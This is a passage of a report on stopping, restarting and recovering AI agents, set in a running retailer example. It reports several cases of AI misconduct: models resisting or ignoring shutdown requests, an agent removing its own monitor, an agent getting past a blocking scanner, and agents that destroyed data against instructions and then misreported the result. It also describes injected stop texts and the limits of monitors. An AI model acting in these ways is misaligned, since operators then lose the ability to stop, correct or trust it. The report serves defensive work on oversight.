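The last row of the table describes an agent that is certain the deletion is good. Its calculation is the same whether or not it is right, so the agent that most needs correcting may see the least reason to accept correction. Carey (2017) raises this objection to the whole approach in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Under this approach, an agent follows a shutdown instruction because the instruction is evidence of what people value. If a programmer's error has left the truth out of the possibilities the agent considers, the instruction may give it no information, and it then loses the incentive to comply.

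Uncertainty won't lead an agent to accept being stopped if it is uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. They would expect it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, even if it was quite uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and was willing to learn from people's reactions.

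An agent can have a reason to bypass even a person who makes no errors of judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves this for cases where the agent and the person each see only part of the situation. For example, a security analyst who sees only a bulk transfer of customer data at 2 a.m. would be right to stop it. The agent has the engineer's instructions, so it can tell that the transfer is legitimate and predict that the analyst will stop it. The best remedy here is to show the analyst the instructions. According to the paper, however, simple measures to encourage deference under partial information can backfire.

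Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the agent in their game can learn what the person wants only by waiting for a decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, try to learn what the person wants from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

These objections all apply to an agent that decides each time whether to obey a stop. A company would want its agent to stop even when the agent's own reasoning favours continuing, so developers also train and test for stopping directly.

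### How models respond to a request to stop

In tests since 2025, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, at rates that varied widely with the model and its instructions.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop when told to. They inserted a request to stop at various points in recorded programming sessions and noted whether seven models agreed, refused, asked for a delay or carried on. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases on average, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for any one model on one set was 11.7 percent. Some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, often because they put the unfinished work first.

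On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied with stop requests when they carried a signature it could check, but failed to comply 23 percent of the time when they didn't. This may be sensible caution, because an unsigned request could come from anyone. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in the files and data that models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, and Fable 5 stopped for one. The rates are uncertain with only 32 fakes per model, but the results suggest that training a model to stop whenever it reads a request would also make it easy for strangers to stop it.

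A model can agree to stop without anything actually stopping. The trials recorded the model's reply and ran no real shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) also treats the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events in its mathematics, and it counts the shutdown as complete only when any sub-agents have shut down too.

### KILLBENCH and agents that belong to someone else

A website under attack by someone else's agent controls the text on its pages, which the agent has to read, but it can't revoke the agent's model credentials or end its process. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a test of whether text on a page can make a malicious agent stop.

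The agents in KILLBENCH browse imitation websites and try to carry out 550 harmful requests, from collecting personal data to spreading misinformation. Some are ordinary agents, some can also read images, some have instructions to ignore any stop text, and some run on a model whose safety training has been removed. The second page each agent visits contains one of four texts: a direct command to stop, a legal warning, a string of characters that a program optimised to trigger refusals, or a text called AutoGuard, which the researchers found by automated search. A halt counts as a success if the agent stops as soon as it reads the text, before doing anything harmful.

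Excluding agents that refused the harmful request on their own, AutoGuard halted 47 percent of agents on average, the direct command 46 percent, the legal warning 23 percent and the optimised string 4 percent. The rates varied widely between agents. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of image-reading agents running on the model Grok-4.3, but only about 16 percent of agents instructed to ignore such text. The legal warning had almost no effect on the model without safety training.

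Lee and colleagues also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents running on one model, GPT-5.2, to see how often the same texts would wrongly stop them.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Direct command | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

The direct command halted only about half the harmful runs but prevented nearly all the harmless work. AutoGuard did better because its text is written to persuade the agent that its task is illegitimate, but it still prevented almost three-quarters of the harmless work that agents would otherwise have finished. If the marketplace where the retailer sells its goods put AutoGuard on every page, it would probably stop the retailer's price-updating agent along with the attackers. Lee and colleagues suggest using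 such text only on sensitive pages, such as payments and bulk downloads, which would reduce wrong stops.

Even these results are an optimistic estimate of how often the text would halt an attacker's agent, because every agent that reached the second page saw the text. A real agent might never open that page, or might drop the text before its model reads it. The researchers ran each combination only once and tested only web agents. They measured whether an agent halted, not whether the harmful task would have succeeded.

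KILLBENCH and ShutdownMod score nearly the same behaviour in opposite ways. An agent that stops because of text it found while working passes KILLBENCH but fails ShutdownMod's test with fake requests. Developers are trying to make agents ignore commands from web pages, because attackers use such commands to hijack them. The more they succeed, the less a website will be able to stop an agent by putting a command on a page. An agent's own operator could resolve the conflict by signing stop requests. For outsiders, Lee and colleagues propose an authenticated channel through which a website could state its rules, but an agent built to cause harm could ignore those too.

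The retailer can cut off its agent's credentials without the agent's agreement. This works even if the agent refuses every request, but it won't reveal the scheduled task that nobody listed. An agent trained to accept a stop could report the task and cancel it before shutting down, and would be less likely to tamper with the controls. But that training might fail just when the agent is confidently wrong, so the retailer still needs to be able to cut off its credentials.

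## When automated repair and a stop act on the same system

An agent can comply fully with a stop and be running again a minute later because other software has restarted it. Many companies use automated remediation, software that detects faults and repairs them without waiting for a person, for example by restarting a crashed program. Unless designed otherwise, it will also restart a program that an operator stopped on purpose, because in both cases it detects only a missing process.

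### The repair loop

Automated remediation software repeatedly observes the system, compares it with a record of how the system should be (the desired state), acts to remove any difference, and checks whether the action worked. Suppose the retailer uses a supervisor, a small program whose desired state is "one copy of the database agent running". It counts the copies every minute. If it finds none, it starts one, and a minute later it counts again.

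When the monitor ends the agent's process at 2 a.m., the supervisor finds no copies running at 2:01 and starts a new one. Both programs are working correctly, but the retailer set up one to end the process and the other to keep it running, and never decided which should take priority.

A job queue can also bring a stopped agent back, though less obviously. The queue assigns a task to a worker program and keeps the task on its list until the worker reports that it has finished. If the worker stops responding, the queue assigns the task to another worker. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task may therefore only move the task to a second copy of the agent. Advice on ServiceNow's website has administrators terminate the running jobs that update an agent's messages and, as a separate step, cancel any execution plan stuck "In Progress".

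Companies also let software renew credentials automatically so that a forgotten expiry date doesn't shut down a service. If an operator revokes the agent's token, the renewal program may find the token invalid and request a new one. Okta's manual procedure guards against this by also disabling the server that issues the tokens.

Rollback software returns a system to an earlier state when errors increase, and a stop can cause errors. Suppose an operator adds the agent to a block list at 2:03, the website starts failing because the transfer is incomplete, and the software restores the configuration it saved at midnight. The midnight block list doesn't include the agent, so the rollback removes the block. The retailer should therefore keep its block lists where a rollback can't change them.

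Failover moves work to a spare machine when the main one stops responding. An operator who cuts the agent's machine off from the network may trigger failover, and the spare then starts its own copy of the agent. CrowdStrike's block on relaunching covers only chosen machines, so it would help only if the spare was one of them. The original copy may still be running on the isolated machine. If someone later reconnects that machine, two copies of the agent will be writing to the same database.

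### The database transfer with and without a latched stop

Suppose the copying stalls at 2 a.m. for lack of disk space, and the agent starts deleting old-server records that the sub-agent has not yet checked. It deletes 10,000 a minute. The monitor takes three minutes to detect the problem and stop the agent, and the supervisor takes one minute to restart it. The restarted agent reads the saved plan and continues deleting.

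| Time | Without a latched stop | With a latched stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent begins deleting unchecked records | The agent begins deleting unchecked records |
| 2:03 | The monitor ends the agent after 30,000 deletions | The monitor ends the agent after 30,000 deletions and records that it must stay stopped |
| 2:04 | The supervisor restarts the agent, which resumes deleting | The supervisor finds the stop on record and pages an engineer |
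| 3:00 | After 15 rounds, the agent has deleted 450,000 records | The total is still 30,000 |
| 5:33 | The agent deletes the last of the 1.6 million unchecked records | The total is still 30,000 |
| 6:00 | The scheduled task switches the website to the new server | The scheduler finds the stop on record and leaves the website alone |

Without the latch, the monitor correctly stops the agent more than fifty times, but the retailer still loses every unchecked record. The latched stop works because it stays in force after the process ends, so it also applies to a new copy of the agent.

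When a stop is wrong, latching it prolongs the interruption. In the original example, the agent was copying records as instructed. The supervisor would have restarted it at 2:01, and the transfer would have finished at 6:01 instead of 6:00, leaving about 6,700 customers missing from the website for a minute. With a latched stop, the transfer would have remained unfinished until someone released it. But the supervisor would have corrected the mistake only by luck, because it had no information about whether the stop was right, so it is better to latch the stop and page someone who can find out.

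### Rules that settle the conflict

A latched stop overrides a restart only if every program that can start the work checks for the stop first. Those programs include the supervisor, the queue, the scheduler and the failover software, and a company can easily forget one. Enforcing the stop at a point that every copy of the agent has to pass through is more reliable. OpenAI's Control Room does this by refusing a stopped job's requests for model output, so a process restarted under the same job number is still refused. According to Raj, OpenAI put the check there because its researchers' programs are varied and change often, while requests to a model pass through a few common paths.

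A smaller company can keep a simple flag outside the agent and have the agent's program read it before every step. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, builds one and stresses that the agent must not be able to change it. In his first example, the agent keeps working if the flag is missing, so it would escape the stop if failover started it on a machine without the flag. The example would be safer if it followed his recommendation that kill switches fail closed.

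The conflict disappears if the operator can change the recorded desired state. Once the record is set to "no copies running", the supervisor enforces the stop by ending any copy it finds, including one that a queue or a spare machine started. This works only if all the repair programs use the same record. If the supervisor and the failover software have separate records, one may keep starting the agent while the other keeps ending it.

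Three further rules limit the damage when nobody has latched the stop. The table applies each one separately to the deletion example.

| Rule | Records deleted by 3 a.m. |
|---|---|
| None | 450,000 |
| Cooling-off period: wait 10 minutes before each restart | 150,000 |
| Circuit breaker: no more restarts after three in 15 minutes | 120,000 |
| Latched stop, or desired state changed to "no copies" | 30,000 |
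| Limit on change: 5,000 deletions an hour without approval | 5,000 |

A cooling-off period gives people time to step in and lets a temporary fault pass. It also keeps software from evaluating a repair before it has had time to work. But it slows the cycle of stops and restarts without ending it, and it delays every legitimate repair by the same ten minutes.

A circuit breaker suspends an automatic action after repeated failures. If three restarts have each ended in another stop, a fourth probably won't help, and the supervisor should page an engineer instead. The supervisor can count its own restarts, so this works even when the monitor comes from a different vendor and shares no information with it. Some circuit breakers try again after a while in case the fault has cleared. That is sensible for a busy web service but not for an agent that a monitor has stopped four times, so only a person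 should reset the breaker for an agent.

Capping how much automation may change at once limits the damage from a mistaken observation. Suppose a health check wrongly reports that 60 of 100 web servers are broken. If the repair software removes all 60, each of the remaining 40 has to handle two and a half times its normal traffic and may fail too. If it may remove only ten, the other 90 each get about 11 percent more traffic. But if all 60 really are broken, 50 of them keep receiving customer traffic until a person steps in.

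The count toward such a limit has to carry over when the agent restarts. Hemingway's first experiment stops an agent after 50 steps, but the count goes back to 1 whenever someone reruns the agent. If the retailer's deletion limit worked like that, 15 copies of the agent could each delete 5,000 records by 3 a.m., for a total of 75,000.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and databases to other companies, had a long outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 because parts of its automation interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes faults in conventional software, but the same faults could occur in software that stops and restarts AI agents.

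DynamoDB is an AWS database service. Other programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan of which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the service can survive the loss of one. The failure then took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
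2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The fast Enactor ran a routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just put into force.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the deletion left DynamoDB's main regional address with no machines behind it. It also stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the fault it had caused. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

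Acting on an outdated check, as the slow Enactor did, could also defeat a latched stop. Suppose the supervisor checks for a stop at 2:03:00 and finds none, the monitor records one at 2:03:01, and the supervisor starts the agent at 2:03:02 based on its earlier check. The remedy is to check again at the moment of starting the agent, and preferably at each of the agent's requests.

Restoring DNS did not end the outage, because other repair systems had begun to have problems. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them and tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, until the software made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. By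 5:28 a.m., the software had registered every server again.

Automation also removed working machines. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began using new machines before the machines' network settings had fully arrived. Healthy machines sometimes failed their health checks, so the software took them out of service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and took them out again. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off automatic failover so that all the healthy machines could return to service. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered.

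Expired credentials caused the slowest recovery. When machines in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not refresh their credentials, automation tried to replace them. No new machines were available, so the affected databases got stuck mid-replacement and could not answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m., but did not finish restoring the databases until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair. A company that revokes an agent's credentials should therefore know what its repair software does with a machine whose credentials no longer work.

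AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. That limit would have been useful in the October failure, when health checks wrongly failed many machines at once.

### When the repairer is an AI agent

AWS's engineers could turn off failover, and the failover software had no way to turn itself back on. An AI repair agent may have broad enough access to reverse a stop. Suppose the retailer tells a repair agent to keep all services running. If someone stops the database agent, the repair agent may find the stop record, mistake it for a configuration error and delete it. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor in October while copying code shows that an agent can disable a control during ordinary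 work.

The repair agent therefore needs permission to read stop records but not to change them. It should have the same read-only access to its own monitor and to the server that issues its credentials. The on-call engineer should be able to stop the repair agent without its help. The retailer shouldn't make the agent responsible for keeping that stop control working, because the control might then be broken when the engineer needs it.

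Stopping a repair agent leaves its work undone. Suppose the agent clears full disks, reruns failed backups and renews certificates, and someone shuts it off from 2 a.m. on Saturday until the office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday. If a disk is 40 percent full and fills by 2 percentage points an hour, it will be full by 8 a.m. on Sunday. The retailer should know which of the agent's duties cannot wait 55 hours and have a simple program or a person ready to take them over. Often the retailer can withdraw only the agent's permission to make changes, so that the agent still reports the filling disk to someone who can deal with it.

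An agent may also be the wrong choice to repair its own mistakes. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When it listed the original folder and found it empty, it declared the stage complete. Asked to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder it had failed to create.

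The agent checked its work, but the check was useless because the original folder would have been empty whether or not the move had succeeded. Counting the files in the new folder would have revealed the failure after the first file. Vanlightly argues that the misunderstanding behind such damage also undermines the repair, so a company may need recovery tools that don't depend on the agent.

His other example supports this. Jason Lemkin reported that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted his production database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then said a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data.

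Both incidents happened in 2025, and newer models may make such mistakes less often. The retailer should still use something other than the database agent to find out which records exist before anyone attempts a repair.

Two repair agents can undo each other's work even when each does its own job correctly. Suppose one frees disk space by deleting old backups, and another keeps 30 days of backups. Each day the first deletes 200 gigabytes, the second recreates them overnight, and both report success. An overall check that looks only for errors would miss the conflict.

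Hemingway retells a story from another developer's post about a similar failure, in which two agents in a four-agent research system sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days while every health check passed. The owners noticed only when the bill reached $47,000. Hemingway doesn't verify the story, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

The retailer can prevent most such conflicts by letting only one agent change each setting or set of files. The disk agent could ask the backup agent to delete something but could not delete it itself. For conflicts nobody anticipated, software can count reversals. If a setting changes from A to B and back three times in a day, the software freezes it and alerts someone. This circuit breaker works without determining which agent is right.

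Testing each agent separately won't reveal these problems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which tests whether agents that have been told to stop lose their access and do nothing more, including when they work as a team. The retailer should leave its supervisor, queues and failover running during the drill, since any of them might bring an agent back. It should also keep watching for longer than the longest delay in any of them, because a five-minute drill would miss a restart by a supervisor that waits ten minutes.

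### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

A company can avoid the conflict between stopping and restarting by keeping the agent's process running, blocking only the harmful action, and telling the agent what it may do instead. Some vendors call this agentic steering.

In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer, a separate model receives the user's original instruction, the current screen and the agent's proposed action. If the model judges the action unsafe or unrelated to the task, the action does not run. The agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else from the same state. Because the blocked action never ran, it leaves no half-finished change to repair.

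The Finnish technology site ETN describes an experiment in which the security company Check Point tested steering. The system compared each action an agent planned with its assigned task, allowed safe actions, blocked dangerous ones and tried to offer a safe alternative. According to Check Point, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, while letting agents finish their tasks almost as often as they did without security.

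ETN gives no figures, so it is unclear how many attacks succeeded or how close "almost as often" was. The experiment took place in a research environment and did not test a commercial product. Check Point also has a financial interest in the result because it sells software for controlling what agents do while they run (Help Net Security, *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane*, 2026).

*Environment Steering*, a paper by university researchers (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar result. Its method tracks how data moves through an agent and the program that runs it, and checks each movement against written rules. When the agent breaks a rule, it receives feedback that directs it towards a safe alternative. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than they did without any defence. A defence can plausibly have this effect because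 an agent diverted by an attacker may never finish its real task.

A steered agent might replace one harmful action with another. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found no case of this in the 31 attempts where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback. That is encouraging, but with so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. The share of unsafe actions prevented rose only modestly, from 89.4 to 92.9 percent across the conditions tested, so about 7 percent still went ahead. The paper reports that the safeguards had no measurable effect on how many legitimate tasks agents completed, but it gives the completion rate as about 71 percent in one place and 34 to 38 percent in another.

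The vendor Airlock Digital claims that blocking an action without explanation can lead an agent to take bigger risks as it looks for another way to finish. Its product gives the agent the reason for a refusal, with an alternative if the administrator has written one (Help Net Security, *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint*, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but OpenAI's long-horizon model did behave like this when it found a way past a scanner that had blocked it. Airlock also claims that this guidance gets the agent to the right outcome on the first retry, which seems optimistic. The system in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows for several failures, giving corrective feedback up to a set number of retries before it permanently blocks the tool call and sends a person the full history.

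Steering would have served the retailer better than a stop in both versions of the 2 a.m. incident. A system that compared the bulk transfer with the engineer's instruction would have let the transfer continue. When the agent later proposed deleting unchecked records, the system could have refused and suggested that the agent pause the copying and ask for more disk space.

Steering is much less suitable for an agent that an attacker controls, because the attacker learns from each refusal where the limits are and can have the agent try again. Check Point itself recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically. But a hijacked agent and an overeager one may both begin by proposing the same deletion, and the system has to respond before anyone knows which one it is dealing with. The retailer could steer the agent after its first two refusals and stop it after the third, or immediately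 if it tries to change its own monitor. That stop should latch, or the supervisor will restart the agent with its refusal count reset to zero.

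## When a stop is wrong: kinds of error and steps of recovery

A latched stop stays in force even when it is a mistake, so someone has to notice and undo it. The mistake may come from a monitor that misjudges an agent, but people also stop the wrong agent, stop too many, stop the right one at a bad moment or release it too early.

### Kinds of error and who pays for them

| Error | Example at the retailer | Who bears most of the cost |
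|---|---|---|
| A harmless agent stopped | The monitor halts the transfer that the engineer ordered | The database team, and customers whose records are on two servers |
| The wrong agent stopped | One copy of the database agent is deleting records, but the operator halts another | Customers whose records the first copy goes on deleting |
| Too much stopped | The operator disables a login that all 33 agents share | Customers waiting for answers from the other agents |
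| A justified stop at a damaging moment | The monitor halts an agent that is deleting unchecked records, halfway through a batch | The database team, which has to sort out the batch |
| A stop released too soon | Someone restarts that agent before anyone has added disk space | Customers whose records it then deletes |

Making the monitor less sensitive would help only with stops of harmless agents. Stopping the wrong agent usually results from poor records of which agent is which. This may be the worst of these errors, because the harmful agent keeps running while everyone believes it has stopped. Shared logins cause stops that are too broad. Preventing a hasty restart, like OpenAI's on 7 July, requires a stricter review.

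The people who order a stop rarely have to repair the damage it causes. A security team gets the blame for a theft it failed to prevent, but the database team does the repairs after a wrong stop, so the security team has a reason to stop agents too readily. The retailer could record the hours each repair takes and share them with the security team, which would show how much work wrong stops cause without punishing anyone.

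Automated protection was making such mistakes long before companies used AI agents, and some of the larger ones are well documented.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, an update from the antivirus company McAfee caused its scanner to mistake a healthy Windows file, svchost.exe, for a virus. The error occurred on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer security team. The scanner quarantined the file, moving it where Windows could not use it. Windows runs many basic services through this file, so the computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly.

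Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) reports that McAfee told corporate customers it had not tested the update on this version of Windows with one version of its scanner. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), an account of a question session with a McAfee engineer, reports that another engineer had changed the company's test setup to match a defence customer's, and nobody had changed it back.

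McAfee estimated that the error affected less than 0.5 percent of its business accounts. But InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that 50,000 computers were restarting at one multinational, and that a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries. One account may cover tens of thousands of computers, so the share of accounts is a poor measure of the harm.

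McAfee released a corrected update the same day, but computers with no network connection could not download it. The company later told customers to carry a repair tool to each computer on a portable drive. Many of these computers could not read a USB drive either, because USB also depended on the quarantined file (BetaNews, *One very false positive*). By late on 22 April, McAfee estimated that most of the computers were working again, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010).

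The repair tool suppressed the false detection and then restored the file, and the user then had to restart the computer (ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* reproduces the instructions). The order mattered because if the tool had restored the file first, the scanner could have quarantined it again.

McAfee promised extra checks on any update that affects critical system files, three rounds of testing, and a laboratory that would test updates on customers' own standard setups. It had also learned that it could not quickly withdraw a bad update already copied to many servers. It offered to pay home users' reasonable repair costs. Business customers got a free year of an automated system check, which would have covered little of the cost of sending technicians to thousands of computers.

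### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was different because its security software crashed, rather than mistaking something harmless for an attack. Part of the software runs in the core of Windows, so the computers running it crashed too.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. An update containing new detection rules required the software to examine a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20. It tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never needed to read it. The program that checked the update before release missed the error because it was written as if the software supplied 21 items.

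CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update reached about 8.5 million Windows computers in those 78 minutes. Withdrawing it did not repair computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a restricted version of Windows, and delete the faulty file, unless the work could be automated. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that about 97 percent were back by 24 July. By 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows computers online.

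CrowdStrike now tests every item with specific values. It also sends such updates to a small group of computers first, widens the group if nothing goes wrong, and lets customers choose when to receive them. In 2010, McAfee's customers considered delaying every update themselves, and 404 Tech Support asked what would happen if everybody did. The fault would then appear later, on everyone's computers at once. A staged rollout avoids this because the vendor makes sure some computers go first, although the last group waits longer for protection against new attacks.

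Customers have borne most of the cost so far. Delta Air Lines claims it lost $550 million and saved $50 million on fuel, while CrowdStrike's lawyer expects a judge to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars" (The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). If the lawyer is right, Delta will bear at least 98 percent of its net loss. A judge dismissed a suit by passengers because the federal law that deregulated airlines overrode their claims (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). A passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case (Curley, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, 2026).

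The retailer could end up in Delta's position if a vendor's monitor wrongly halted its database agent. Before giving the vendor the power to halt the agent, the retailer should find out how much the vendor would have to pay for a wrongful halt.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

Railway runs other companies' software and databases, partly on servers it rents from Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google wrongly suspended Railway's account, according to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* reports that Google had detected a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway claims that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. InfoQ (2026) found no public explanation from Google, so outsiders cannot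 tell why the system suspended Railway or whether Google warned the company.

Railway regained its account at 22:29 UTC. It dates the suspension to 22:20, but its own monitoring had detected failures at 22:10, so the suspension probably began earlier. Even so, it lasted only about 20 minutes. Recovery took much longer:

| Time (UTC) | What returned |
|---|---|
| 22:29 | Access to the account, with every server stopped and the disks unreachable |
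| 23:54 | The last of the disks |
| 01:38 | Network traffic |
| 02:55 | The dashboard that customers use |
| 03:59 | The first new deployments of customers' software |
| 06:14 | The remaining services, after which Railway only monitored them |

The damage also spread after Google lifted the suspension. Railway's network used a directory hosted at Google to find each customer's software. Temporary copies of this directory began to expire at 22:35. Software on Railway's own machines and at AWS was still running, but the network could no longer find it, so by the peak of the outage every Railway customer was offline.

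Railway took responsibility for depending so heavily on one provider and is removing that dependency. One of its customers told InfoQ's readers about having to make an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, even though the customer had no part in the dispute.

After an earlier mistaken suspension, Google had stopped automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they paid offline, and had introduced a delay for those who paid online, 9to5Google reports. Those rules may not have protected Railway, because this time Google was looking for cryptocurrency mining, not payment fraud.

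### Confirming the mistake and releasing the stop

The retailer can recover from a wrong stop in one night if it takes the steps in a sensible order. Suppose the 2 a.m. stop halted the agent, the sub-agent and the copying program, and is also blocking the six o'clock task.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | Notice the error | The on-call database engineer reads the alert that accompanies every automatic stop |
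| 2:30 | Confirm it | She finds the instruction in the task record and phones the colleague who gave it |
| 2:40 | Release the stop | She postpones the six o'clock task, then lets the agent start with permission to read both servers but not to change them |
| 2:45 | Reconcile the work | She establishes which server holds the valid record for each customer |
| 3:30 | Restore access | The agent can change records again, and finishes the transfer at 7:30 |
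| 9:00 | Tell those affected | The retailer writes to customers whose changes failed overnight |
| That week | Record the case and adjust the monitor | The database and security teams review it together |

Wrong stops can go unnoticed for hours, because a stopped agent doesn't report the problem and the person who set the task may be asleep. An alert should therefore go to someone who knows the work, even when the monitor has already stopped the agent.

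The monitor cannot confirm its own mistake, since it would probably produce the same result from the same evidence. SSLMate, a company that manages website security certificates, had this problem with Google's cloud in 2025. Its owner, Andrew Ayer, writes on his blog, agwa.name, that he appealed against a partial suspension on a Friday and received an automated email on Sunday saying that Google had suspended the company's access completely. Google restored access on Monday, shortly after his complaint reached the front page of a popular discussion site, but did not explain the suspension.

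Boing Boing (2025) reports that during an earlier suspension, in May 2024, Ayer could not log in to get the information that Google's support staff needed from him. The retailer should therefore keep its task records and phone numbers somewhere it can still reach when the agent is stopped.

As with McAfee's repair tool, the engineer also has to add an exception before releasing the stop, so that the monitor doesn't stop the agent again. The exception should cover only this agent, these two servers and this transfer, and should expire when the transfer ends.

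Postponing the six o'clock task is just as important, because releasing the stop would also allow that task to run. By 6 a.m. the agent would have copied another million records, but the website would switch to a server that still lacked 600,000 customers.

### Resume, reverse or repair

Releasing the stop changes what the agent may do but does not change the records. At 2 a.m., 60 percent of the records had moved. A vendor's "Restore" command would leave the other 1.6 million records on the old server, along with a half-copied batch and outdated versions of the records that had moved.

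If the agent resumes, it keeps the 2.4 million finished records, deals with the interrupted batch and copies the rest. Resuming is usually best after a wrong stop, because the transfer was legitimate. The engineer must first check that the plan still fits the situation. If the new server has since run short of space, for example, resuming would cause a real incident.

Reversing the transfer returns everything to the old server. Suppose 24,000 of the 2.4 million customers have changed an address or placed an order since their records moved. Those changes exist only on the new server, so the retailer has to copy them back before the website uses the old server for everyone again. Copying them would take less than four minutes at the agent's usual speed, plus time for checking. Reversing the transfer is a good choice if it cannot finish before the morning's customers arrive.

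Restoring a backup is a poor way to undo one agent's work if other people have kept using the system, because that erases their work too. If the retailer restored the old server from its 8 p.m. backup, it would lose all 24,000 changes and anything the other 1.6 million customers had done since then.

Repair is necessary when neither server has a correct set of records. Suppose nobody noticed the stop, the scheduled task ran anyway, and 300 of the missing customers couldn't find their accounts at 6 a.m. and opened new ones. Each customer now has an old account with their past orders and a new one with today's. Resuming would create duplicates, and reversing would lose today's orders. Someone has to merge the accounts, probably checking some by hand.

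The engineer should choose by examining the records herself, since the agent may be as wrong about its own work as Gemini CLI was.

### Preparing work for interruption

A stop does less damage if the agent's work is easy to resume. The simplest preparation is a checkpoint, a saved record of how far the work has got. If the agent moves records in batches of 10,000, each taking 90 seconds, and saves a checkpoint after every batch, the engineer has to examine at most 10,000 records after a stop. With hourly checkpoints, the engineer might have to examine 400,000. The checkpoint must be stored outside the agent's process, or it will be lost when the process ends.

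A stop can also come after the agent finishes a batch but before it saves the checkpoint, in which case the agent will repeat the batch when it resumes. Saving the checkpoint before the batch would be worse, because the agent might then skip a batch it never copied. The usual solution is to save the checkpoint after each batch and make every operation safe to repeat.

An operation is safe to repeat if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. "Set this customer's credit to $10" is safe to repeat, but "add $10 to this customer's credit" adds $20 if it runs twice. For payments, the agent can give each payment a unique number and reuse that number when it retries, so that the payment company ignores the duplicate request.

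Repeating a copy can overwrite newer data. Suppose the agent copies a customer's record to a new server at 1:50, and she changes her address there at 1:55. If the agent repeats the copy at 3:30, the old address will replace the new one. The copying program should check which version is newer before it writes.

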